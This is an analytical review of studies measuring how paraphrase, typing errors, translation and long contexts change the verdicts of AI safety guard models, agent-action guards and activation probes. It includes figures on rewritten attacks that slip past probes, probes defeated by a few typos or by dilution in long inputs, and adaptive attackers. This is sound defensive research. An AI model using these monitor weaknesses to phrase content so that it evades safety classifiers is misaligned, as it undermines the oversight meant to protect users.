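Verdicts on ambiguous replies flip often, as expected, because a reply with a score of 0.45 needs only a small change to cross 0.5. A flip from the confidently unsafe band is a more serious inconsistency because it requires the logit difference to change by at least 1.1.

The figures for safe replies matter most to ordinary users, whose conversations are mostly harmless. Ordinary paraphrases caused each of the six guards to flag fewer than 1% of confidently safe replies. The four styles raised that share to between 6% and 49%, and in each family the smaller guard did worse. Pinneri and Louizos don't say how many rewritings each reply received. If there was one per style, and each had the same independent chance of causing a flip, the 49% for the smaller Granite Guardian would correspond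 to about 16% per rewriting.

### Bands with few replies

The flip rates for unsafe replies are much less certain than they look. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many replies fell into each band, but the unrounded percentages imply a minimum. The smaller Granite Guardian's rate of 35.71% requires at least 14 replies, with 5 flips, and the smaller ShieldGemma's rate of 53.12% requires at least 32, with 17 flips. If the first band did hold only 14 replies, one more flip would have raised the rate from 36% to 43%, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 65%. This column is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the guards.

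The safe band must be far larger than the other two, because a nonzero flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies. This affects the headline figures, since the average flip rate Pinneri and Louizos give for each guard is the unweighted mean of its three bands. For the larger Llama Guard the average is 44.5%, though most replies were probably in the band where only 0.25% flipped.

By a rough calculation, the share of all replies that flipped could be far lower than the average of 44.5%. For the same guard, 59.09% of the replies with a probability of "safe" below 0.5 flipped, which is consistent with 13 of 22, while only 0.54% of those above 0.5 did. If there were 22 replies below 0.5 and 1,500 above, about 21 of the 1,522 flipped, or roughly 1.4%. The 44.5% average describes an artificial collection with equal numbers of unsafe, ambiguous and safe replies. The average may still interest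 an operator who worries mainly about unsafe texts, but it doesn't measure how often paraphrasing changes a verdict in general.

The percentages also depend on where the bands begin and end. Temperature scaling, a correction for overconfidence, divides all of a guard's logits by a constant. With a constant of 5, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.31. No score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. Yet when Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to the larger ShieldGemma, the flip rate in its ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3%, because many stable replies had moved into that band from the safe one. Two guards that return the same verdicts can therefore have very different flip rates in a band if one gives more extreme probabilities.

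### Scores that rise and scores that fall

Rewording moved the scores in both directions. In one example from the larger Llama Guard, the probability of "safe" fell from 0.98 to 0.61 when "That's a great point." became "Boom! That's the truth." In another, it rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in." became "Prevent any unauthorized access." The logit difference moved 3.4 towards "unsafe" in the first example and 3.5 towards "safe" in the second. Pinneri and Louizos picked these pairs as illustrations, so they indicate how large a change can be but not its typical size.

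Paraphrasing was much more likely to change a guard's verdict on replies it had rated unsafe than on replies it had rated safe. Regression to the mean may partly explain this. The guards rated most replies as safe, so an unusually low probability of "safe" may be partly due to the reply's particular wording, in which case its paraphrases will tend to score higher.

The larger Granite Guardian fits this explanation. Only 24% of its ambiguous replies flipped, but 80% of all replies below 0.5 did, even though the rate in the confidently unsafe band was 60%. Replies between 0.25 and 0.5 must therefore have flipped more than 80% of the time, and those between 0.5 and 0.75 less than 24%. Two replies equally close to the boundary could differ greatly in how easily a paraphrase flipped them.

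When the verdict flips between two texts with the same meaning, one verdict is wrong, but the replies had no human labels to show which. Some of the flips from "unsafe" to "safe" may have corrected false alarms.

Pinneri and Louizos avoided this problem by using a list of refusals written and checked by hand. Declining to answer is harmless whatever the question was, so a guard that flags a refusal has made a mistake. They compared the guard's scores for each refusal with its scores for a standard one, across many prompts. The larger Llama Guard gave every refusal on the list an average probability of at least 0.959 of being safe. But for 12 of the 19 rewordings, the probability differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. Since the standard refusal averaged 0.999, the guard almost certainly classified a harmless refusal as unsafe with high confidence in these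 cases. The guard also takes the user's prompt as input, and the most likely explanation is that a hateful prompt sometimes influenced its verdict on the reply.

How unusual a refusal sounded did not predict its worst result. The largest difference was 0.96 for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." and 0.98 for a polite suggestion to change the subject. One refusal in pirate talk also reached 0.98, but another, which began "Ahoy, matey!", never exceeded 0.50. A single bad prompt can produce a large maximum, but these results are still evidence against the idea that a guard's errors simply grow as the wording gets stranger.

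False alarms on harmless prompts can be much more common than this, though rewording doesn't always cause them. Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, tested five classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two collections of requests that look riskier than they are. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. These false-positive rates don't measure how often rewording flipped a verdict, because a classifier that flags nearly every paraphrase may well have flagged the originals too.

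Punjabi also tested whether classifiers score original prompts systematically differently from their paraphrases. If they don't, the original should be equally likely to take any place when all the versions are ranked by score. The ranks departed from this pattern for all five classifiers. Either the classifiers responded to something typical of paraphrases, or the paraphrases had lost some of the alarming words that made the original prompts difficult.

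### Reworded instructions with the action held fixed

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's guards instead had to allow or block the next action of an agent working in a simulated bank, travel service, office suite or Slack workspace. At each of 1,220 steps, a guard saw the user's instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions so far, and the action the agent proposed to take next. The steps shared only 58 distinct instructions, and each instruction had six English rewordings: one with typing errors, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one wordy and polite, one casual, and one written by a person who had not seen the language model's versions.

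Of the 19 guards, 14 were general language models prompted to act as guards, four were models built specifically to judge agents, and one was a control that never saw the user's instruction. The general models ranged from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a leading commercial model, to open models with about 4 billion parameters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each cloud-hosted guard three times on each text, because such models can return different verdicts on identical input.

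The table gives results for nine of the guards. The last column is the flip rate over all six rewordings minus the flip rate for the placebo, which changed only the spacing.

| Guard | Verdicts changed by the placebo (%) | Verdicts changed by each rewording (%) | Average excess over the placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 1.9–2.9 | 0.6 |
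| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7 | 12.4–14.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.6 | 1.6–3.7 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 4.3–6.1 | 1.4 |
| TS-Guard (built for agents) | 4.5 | 4.6–6.4 | 1.4 |
| Safiron (built for agents) | 0.4 | 0.7–2.6 | 1.3 |
| AgentDoG (built for agents) | 2.4 | 2.1–5.4 | 1.8 |
| ShieldAgent (built for agents) | 1.6 | 2.4–7.1 | 3.5 |

Every rewording changed at least 12% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, but so did the placebo, which changed only the spacing, so nearly all of these flips are noise. Without the placebo, gpt-oss-120b would look like the guard most sensitive to wording. ShieldAgent changed fewer verdicts but was more sensitive to wording, because it was much steadier than gpt-oss-120b when only the spacing changed.

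Subtracting the placebo rate slightly understates the effect in a noisy guard, because noise can undo a flip as well as cause one. If a rewording would flip a share w of verdicts by itself, and noise independently flips a share q, the observed rate is

$$w(1-q) + q(1-w) = w + q - 2wq$$

Subtracting q leaves w(1 − 2q), so dividing this excess by 1 − 2q gives the true effect, w. For gpt-oss-120b, q is 0.127, so an excess of 0.6 points implies a true effect of about 0.8 points. The correction is tiny for the other guards.

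The limit of 1.4 points for general models is an average over the six rewordings, and single rewordings sometimes had larger effects. The wordy and polite style exceeded the placebo by 2.3 points in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, and the human paraphrase exceeded it by 5.5 points in ShieldAgent. The results also depended on the threshold for blocking. The guards' answers were combined into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the main analysis counted an action as blocked at 0.5 or above. When only a score of 1 counted, the average excess over the placebo rose from 1.4 to 2.7 points in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and from 0.5 to 2.0 in the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B. Because the scores had only three levels, smaller changes in a guard's confidence would have gone unnoticed.

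As with the paraphrased replies, the effects varied in direction. Wordy politeness lowered the false-positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and that of TS-Guard by 2.8, but raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0. New vocabulary lowered TS-Guard's rate by 2.0 points and raised that of Gemma 4 26B by the same amount. An operator couldn't correct for a style by moving every guard's threshold in the same direction, because the same style made some guards stricter and others more lenient. The only statistically significant loss of recall was 1.3 points, for gpt-oss-120b with terse instructions.

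Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable under rewording, evidently because it judged the actions from the rest of the record without relying on the user's instruction. On the original wording, a control using the same model without the instruction gave the same verdict as the full guard in all 3,660 comparisons. Rewording the instruction therefore couldn't have affected Gemini much, and the result doesn't show how it would handle unusual wording in text its verdicts depended on. Gemini also wrote four of the six rewordings, which might favour it, but a guard that doesn't use the instruction gains little from that.

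Some other guards seemed to compare the instruction with the record. In about 60% of steps, the agent's earlier thoughts or actions repeated most of the content words of the original instruction. On those steps, the effect of rewording the instruction exceeded the placebo's by 2.1 points for TS-Guard, compared with 0.2 points on the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.9 and 0.1. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that these guards react to a mismatch between the request and the agent's version of it. If so, some of the flips come from that mismatch and wouldn't occur if a guard were given the same unusual wording alone.

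### Two ways of counting

Pinneri and Louizos's rates are higher partly because a single flip among all of a reply's paraphrases was enough to count. If each of n rewordings has an independent probability p of changing the verdict, the chance of at least one flip is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each paraphrase independently has only a 6.7% chance of changing the verdict, at least one in a set of ten will change it 50% of the time. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results would also look less reassuring if they had counted changes across a set, as Pinneri and Louizos did. Over six independent rewordings, an excess of 1.4 points per rewording becomes about 8%, and ShieldAgent's 3.5 points becomes 19%.

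Real flips aren't independent. A borderline text may flip under most of its paraphrases and a clear one under none, so the share of texts with at least one flip is smaller than the formula gives. The relevant measure for a user who phrases a request once is the rate per rewording. The share with at least one flip matters more when someone can try many phrasings, or when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

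A study of typing errors shows the difference on a single set of verdicts. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guards, plus one general model with two different prompts, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones, and put one typing error into each keyword. With correct spelling, the 15 set-ups missed an average of 7 of the 100 unsafe prompts. With a mixture of typing errors, they missed 17. Bassani and Sanchez made five misspelled versions of each prompt, and if a prompt counts as missed when at least one version gets through, the average is 31. (The study also covered deliberate disguises and attacks, to which most of the models were vulnerable.)

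The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2 of the 100 unsafe prompts with mixed typing errors, but they also flagged between 10 and 50 of the 100 harmless prompts with such errors, compared with 1 to 3 when the spelling was correct. No other model flagged more than 3. Misspelling itself apparently made the Granite Guardian models more likely to flag a prompt, which kept their recall high but caused false alarms for people who type badly. A test on unsafe prompts alone would have missed these false alarms and made the models look robust.

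Typing errors had almost no effect in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, where no guard exceeded its placebo by more than about a point. The errors affected only 8% of the eligible words and left names, dates and amounts unchanged, whereas Bassani and Sanchez changed every keyword and misspelled the text that the guard had to judge.

This last difference also applies to Pinneri and Louizos, and counting can't explain it. They reworded the reply that the guard was judging, so any cue in its words could change. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded a background instruction but left the action unchanged, so one would expect their rewording to have a smaller effect even on the same guard.

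The guards also differed. Pinneri and Louizos tested specialised classifiers from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, while most of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's were general models from 2025 and 2026, some of them very strong. Specialised training may be part of the problem, because the two guards that moved most under English rewording, ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, were both built for the task. Size may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because general models with 4 billion parameters stayed within 1.4 points on average. No guard appeared in both studies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from an easier test. Translating the same instructions changed considerably more verdicts in many of the guards, so the test could detect an effect of language.

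### Whether the rewordings kept their meaning

The most basic doubt about a high flip rate is that the paraphrases may not mean the same as the originals. This problem came up in research on text classifiers before guard models existed. Several groups wrote programs that replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changed its verdict, and reported very high success rates. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four of these programs against BERT-based classifiers that sorted news articles by topic and reviews by sentiment. Three of the programs changed between 65% and 93% of the verdicts.

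Hauser and colleagues then asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the replacements preserved the meaning. They showed 100 replacements from each program in context, with the changed word highlighted. The best program's replacements averaged 3.5, and only 24% scored above 5, the level for "somewhat agree". The worst program's averaged 1.9, and 3% scored above 5. The replacements often fitted the sentence but meant something else.

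Most of the altered texts contained several replacements, and a text keeps its meaning only if every replacement does. If 24% of replacements are acceptable and they are independent, about 6% of texts with two replacements are acceptable, and about 1% of texts with three. Hauser and colleagues used the number of replacements in each text to estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful changes had not preserved the meaning. They argue that earlier studies missed this because they asked people whether two long documents were similar, and people tend to say yes without checking every word.

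Those programs searched for replacements that changed the verdict, so they favoured ones that altered the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos's paraphraser worked without using the guards' verdicts, and its paraphrases probably preserve the meaning much better. But counting a reply as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict introduces a milder form of the same bias, because one paraphrase that alters the meaning may be enough to flip it.

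Some published pairs clearly differ in meaning. "Don't let anyone in." excludes everyone, while "Prevent any unauthorized access." excludes only people without permission. In another pair, a statement became a question. In a third, a formal sentence about people having to return to their own countries became a familiar anti-immigrant phrase, and the guard's probability of "safe" fell from 0.50 to 0.02, which was arguably an appropriate response to the change.

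The automatic check was also weaker than the precision of over 90% suggests. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge, the same Qwen model that generated the paraphrases, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They counted a pair as equivalent if its rating was at least 4 out of 5. Of the pairs that the judge labelled equivalent, 64% met that standard. Precision rose to 83% when they accepted only labels to which the judge gave a probability of at least 0.95. At 0.98 it reached 92%, but the judge accepted only 24 pairs and missed more than nine in ten of the equivalent ones. The paper mentions 0.95 as an example of an optional setting, so 83% is a more natural figure for the paraphrases than 92%.

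A small share of bad paraphrases can inflate the flip rate a great deal. Let v be the share whose meaning has changed. The rate per paraphrase is then

$$f_{\text{observed}} = (1-v)\,f_{\text{same}} + v\,f_{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a guard model changes its verdict on 3% of paraphrases that keep a text's meaning and 30% of those that change it. The last column of the table assumes ten independent paraphrases per text.

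| Paraphrases with a changed meaning | Flips per paraphrase | Texts with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 44% |
| 17% | 7.6% | 55% |
| 36% | 12.7% | 74% |

If only 10% of the paraphrases are invalid, those account for more than half of all flips. The last two rows use the shares of invalid pairs that precisions of 83% and 64% would imply.

The true share was probably lower than 36%, because precision depends on how many of the candidates are good before filtering. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, and a model instructed to preserve the meaning should succeed more often than that. The judge accepted 57% of the equivalent test pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of the paraphrases were valid before filtering and the judge performed equally well on them, about 96% of those it accepted would be valid. However, the judge may have accepted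 more than 10% of the failed paraphrases, because it was judging its own work and because a failed paraphrase is usually closer to the original than the two texts in a random unequal pair are to each other.

This affects some of Pinneri and Louizos's results more than others. It can't have inflated the rate for safe replies under ordinary paraphrasing by much, since that rate was below 1%. The errors on hand-checked refusals don't depend on the automatic judge. The rates for the four styles are the most doubtful, because a small model that writes melodrama or pirate talk is likely to add threats, insults or exaggeration. A guard that flags such a rewriting of a safe reply might be responding to what was added.

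Demirkiran and Ernstberger set a stricter standard, counting two instructions as equivalent only if a competent assistant would take exactly the same actions in response to both, on the same objects and under the same conditions. Automatic checks required the rewordings to keep every file name, date and amount, and rejected any that added urgency or permission. The main judge, a different model from the one that wrote the rewordings, found 521 of 522 rewritten instructions equivalent, and a second judge found 516. One person read all 580 rewrites in the preregistered part, which included translations, and rejected none but repaired one Turkish translation.

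These checks make invalid pairs an unlikely cause of the remaining flips, but they also keep the rewordings fairly close to the original instructions, since every name, date and condition has to be preserved. Within those limits, the amount of rewording made little difference. Demirkiran and Ernstberger divided the rewordings into three groups by how many characters had changed, and the flip rate rose clearly with the amount of change in only two guards, from 0.6% to 1.6% in Gemma 4 26B and from 0.7% to 1.8% in Qwen 3.5 4B. Their English rewordings covered common ways of varying a request, and none was as far from everyday English as Shakespeare or legalese.

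## Probes that read a model's internal activations

Unlike a guard model, a probe uses activations that the protected model has already computed from the text. This might make the probe less sensitive to misspellings, since a model that correctly interprets a misspelt request may represent it much like the correct version. The probe's sensitivity depends mainly on which tokens it uses. A few typing errors can make a probe that reads a single token give many more wrong verdicts, but they hardly affect probes that combine many tokens.

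### From activations to a verdict

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer every token has an activation vector h, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The system then compares this score with a threshold, as it would a guard model's score. Developers usually fit w and b to labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Some take a shortcut and set w to the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built such a probe from ten labelled pairs in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes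 For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a classifier.

A text has many tokens, so a probe needs a rule for choosing or combining them, which is called pooling. If s_j is the score of token j out of n, the common rules are

$$s_{\text{last}} = s_n, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_j s_j, \qquad s_{\text{attention}} = \sum_j a_j s_j$$

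The probe calculates the attention weights a_j, which add up to 1, from the activations with a second learned vector. An odd word that changes token j's score by δ changes the mean by δ/n and the attention score by roughly a_jδ. It changes the maximum only if that token had the highest score before the change or has it afterward.

Suppose an unsafe request has 20 tokens. One token scores 4, the last scores 3, and the other 18 score 1 each. A safe request also has 20 tokens, all scoring −3. The table gives the unsafe request's score before and after unusual wording changes some of the token scores by 4.

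| Pooling | Unsafe request, last token falls | Unsafe request, ten ordinary tokens fall | Safe request, one middle token rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.95 → 0.27 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Maximum | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 0.73 |

The mean still works with one odd token but not with ten. The maximum works in both cases, but a single token can cause a false alarm. Attention can behave like either, depending on how evenly it weights the tokens. The example leaves out that real activations also carry information from earlier tokens, so an error at one token can affect later ones.

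### A few typing errors

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how small writing errors affect probes. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, using 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. Their main probe read the last token of the user's message in the model's final layer. They then made an average of 3.3 character changes to each test text, mostly near the end, to introduce ordinary errors in spelling, capitalisation or punctuation.

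With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, misspellings reduced the probe's recall on malicious texts from 97.4% to 85.4%. David and colleagues had already reset the threshold for the misspelt texts, so adjusting it further couldn't recover the loss without more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

The effect barely shows in AUROC, a common summary measure that gives the chance that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one. It fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. Most scores barely changed, and the median change for malicious texts was zero, but the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49. Random variation in computing can't explain drops of this size. When *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) changed the batch size and numerical precision, fewer than one in a thousand of the probes' verdicts on prompts flipped.

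David and colleagues trace the loss to a large but local disturbance. In Llama, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, a typing error rotated the misspelt token's activation vector by 43° to 56° on average and left its length about the same. For comparison, the last-token vectors of two different prompts in Llama were only about 35° apart. The typing errors in this test didn't change the number of tokens, so splitting words into more tokens was not the cause. The disturbance shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

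Turning a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip a distance of

$$2R\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

If w has length 1, this is also the most that a linear probe's score can change before the sigmoid. The actual change can be much smaller, because movement at right angles to w has no effect on the score. An error ten tokens before the end turned the last token's vector by 3° to 5°, while changing the final punctuation mark turned it by 8° to 26°.

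Pooling should help if the disturbance is local, and it did help. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Tokens the probe uses | A few slips, mostly near the end | Every second word misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of the whole message, after a small neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
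| Attention over the whole message | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over the whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over a whole message protected against a few errors but not against errors throughout, as in the example above. A more complex classifier didn't help by itself. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe.

A language model acting as judge found that the three models understood 96% to 100% of the lightly misspelt requests in each group to be asking for the same thing as the clean versions. The heavily misspelt texts are less clear evidence against the probes. The models still understood most of them, but between a quarter and a half of their answers differed in substance from their answers to the clean versions. Some of the changes in activations may therefore reflect a change in what the model was about to do. Wording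 can also change a model's behaviour without any misspelling. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma 4 31B complied with 53% of requests in their most indirect wording and 2% in their bluntest.

David and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing where the probe reads. They appended about 30 tokens of fixed text to the user's message and retrained the probe to read the end of that text, where the disturbance should have faded. The loss from the slips fell from 12 points to 0.6. Recall on clean texts also rose, from 97.4% to 99.3%, so the added text must have helped in other ways.

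These results come from test texts in the same 29 datasets that the probe was trained on. Switching to new datasets lowered its recall much more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested it on datasets they had left out of training, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% averaged 38.9% before any typing errors. Typing errors lowered it by another 3.5 points. This loss was smaller partly because recall was already low. On the two datasets where recall had stayed above 80%, typing errors lowered it by 8 and 11 points. The added text raised recall on clean texts to 47.2% but didn't reduce the loss from typing errors, which was 4.5 points.

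### Lost information or a shifted score

When a probe misses a reworded request, the protected model may not have registered the harm, or may have registered it in a way that the probe's score doesn't reflect. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by testing Qwen 2.5 32B on 151 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. Schwarz changed the characters throughout the requests in two conspicuous ways and asked the model which request in each pair would be more harmful to fulfil, presenting each pair in both orders.

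The model chose correctly in both orders for 144 of the 151 original pairs, and for 146 and 144 of the altered ones. The probe's recall, however, fell from 95% to 58% with one change and 62% with the other. Schwarz then kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly throughout and whose harmful request the probe had originally flagged. In 37% and 33% of these, the altered harmful request no longer exceeded the threshold. A control that altered only function words, such as articles and prepositions, had this effect in one of 138 pairs.

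The changes reduced AUROC from 0.82 to 0.73 and 0.72, so the scores also separated harmful from harmless requests less well. If every score had fallen by the same amount, AUROC would have stayed the same and a lower threshold would have fully corrected the drop.

However, the probe used only the first 64 tokens of each request, and every altered request was longer than that, while the model saw both requests in full. With each change, the probe also gave exactly equal scores to the two requests in 12 pairs, which had never happened with the originals, most likely because those requests differed only after the cutoff. Some of the lost information therefore never reached the probe, and the test can't show how much of the effect came from the unusual characters. The model's task was also easier, because it compared the two requests while the probe had to score each one alone.

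Schwarz's main experiment is better evidence that activations can contain information that a probe misses. It used unaltered requests and probes for five models, and took w from the average difference between 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests. On 70 new pairs that matched in topic, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. Yet the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs.

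Choosing a new threshold from matched pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33% over the two classes. In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, AUROC rose to between 0.98 and 0.995, so the activations contained the distinction and the original w had missed much of it. Part of the distinction may have been vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words also reached 0.955 after training on the matched pairs.

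A probe's threshold can fail on new texts even where its direction w still works. Sadhu and colleagues tested their probe on types of text they had left out when calculating w, and AUROC averaged 0.73. But when they also used a threshold from other types, the false-positive rate rose as high as 77% to 94%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that thresholds didn't carry over between datasets, and its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

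*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The paper attributes much of this to trigger words, and the probes generalised about equally badly whether they read the first, middle or last layer. Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so probes don't have to react to alarming words in this way. However, Schwarz's probes also flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, so a good result on one set of harmless texts is weak evidence about another.

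### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues faced shifts of this kind when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on long inputs, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a longer text. An automatic check confirmed that the rewritten attacks still produced harmful answers. The table gives error rates in percent for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a guard.

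| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Window probe, highest window average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Window probe, highest single tokens | 8.1 | 1.7 | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

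The mean failed on long inputs because, as the formula suggests, it diluted the signal. The long prompts held close to a million tokens, so a request of 100 tokens made up about one part in ten thousand of the average. The window probes avoid this dilution because, during training, they calculate an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keep only the highest. They did nearly as well on long inputs as an attention probe that was trained on long prompts and cost 22 times as much to train.

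Taking a maximum can also cause errors, as in the example of the safe request. One probe that took maxima in both training and use missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. No design was best on every test, and the differences between the best ones were within the margin of error. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues say their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

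*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports similar dilution in a classifier that compares last-token activations with those of 100 labelled examples. The classifier's average AUROC fell from 0.74 on short prompts to 0.55 on long ones. Using longer examples raised the long-prompt average to 0.72, and reading the activations at regular intervals raised it to 0.83. These tests changed the length of a text rather than its wording, but a brief harmful passage in unusual words would be diluted in the same way.

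### Compared with guard models

The rewritten attacks on Gemini allow the most direct comparison of probes with prompted models, because both were tested on the same texts. Google's chosen probe, which uses the highest window average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of the short attacks. On the rewritten attacks, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. But the window probe that used the highest single tokens missed 23%, so the pooling method mattered almost as much as the choice between a probe and a prompted model. The comparison also depends on the kind of rewriting. On the known jailbreaks, many of which alter or add to the text mechanically, the chosen probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%.

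The evidence on typing errors is indirect. Misspelt keywords lowered the recall of Bassani and Sanchez's guards by an average of 10 points. The last-token probe in *Latent Undertow* lost slightly more than that after far fewer errors, while the attention probe lost only about 4 points when every second word was misspelt. The texts and thresholds differed, so these figures support only a rough ranking in which last-token probes are more fragile than typical guards and well-pooled probes are probably about as robust as guards.

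Guards look steadiest in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, where English rewordings hardly affected general-purpose models. Those rewordings left the judged action unchanged, whereas *ToolRosetta* (2026) changed the form of the action itself, for example by writing it as a shell command. Leading general-purpose models stayed stable. Among guards built specifically for agents, TS-Guard's rate of changed verdicts was 15.6 percentage points higher than under a placebo, and the false-positive rates of three others rose by 27 to 47 points.

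I therefore expect a strong general model that reads the text to be less sensitive to wording than most probes, and a probe with good pooling to be no more sensitive than many small specialised guards. No published test has yet run the same everyday paraphrases through last-token probes, pooled probes and guards at matched false-positive rates, which would be needed to settle the ranking.

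## Dialects and less common languages

Unlike a typing error, a dialect or a less common language is ordinary for the people who use it and unusual only in the training data. More than 30 million people speak African American English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Yet it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, a figure that *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) takes from earlier work. If a dialect raises a classifier's scores, its speakers run a higher risk of a false alarm every time they write in it.

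### Translated instructions

Most English rewordings hardly affected the agent guards in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, but translation affected many of them more. The table shows how many percentage points higher the flip rate was for translated instructions than for the placebo in nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
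|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four models built to judge agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

English rewordings exceeded the placebo by an average of 1.4 points in the same nine guards. French therefore had about the same effect as a rewording, and Amharic had about three times the effect. Much of the Amharic average comes from two guards, ShieldAgent (about 10 points) and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B (about 7). Without them, the average is still higher for Amharic (3.2 points) than for French (1.3).

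The errors differed between guards. This table shows how often some of the guards blocked unsafe and harmless steps when the instruction was in English, and the range of changes in those rates across the other languages.

| Guard | Recall in English (%) | Harmless steps blocked in English (%) | Change in recall (points) | Change in harmless steps blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
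| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 7.2 | −0.4 to 0.0 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7 | 33.8 | −0.6 to +1.7 | −0.8 to +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100 | 30.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 to +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0 | 17.2 | −7.4 to −3.1 | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8 | 43.8 | −1.4 to +2.3 | −7.6 to −3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 98.9 | 37.1 | +0.3 to +1.1 | −0.1 to +1.2 |

The leading commercial models' results barely changed, though Claude Sonnet 5 was tested only in German, French and Turkish, and Gemini's verdicts didn't depend on the instruction in any language. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, while every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this a tendency, not a rule, because TS-Guard, with 7.6 billion parameters, also blocked more harmless steps in three of the languages.

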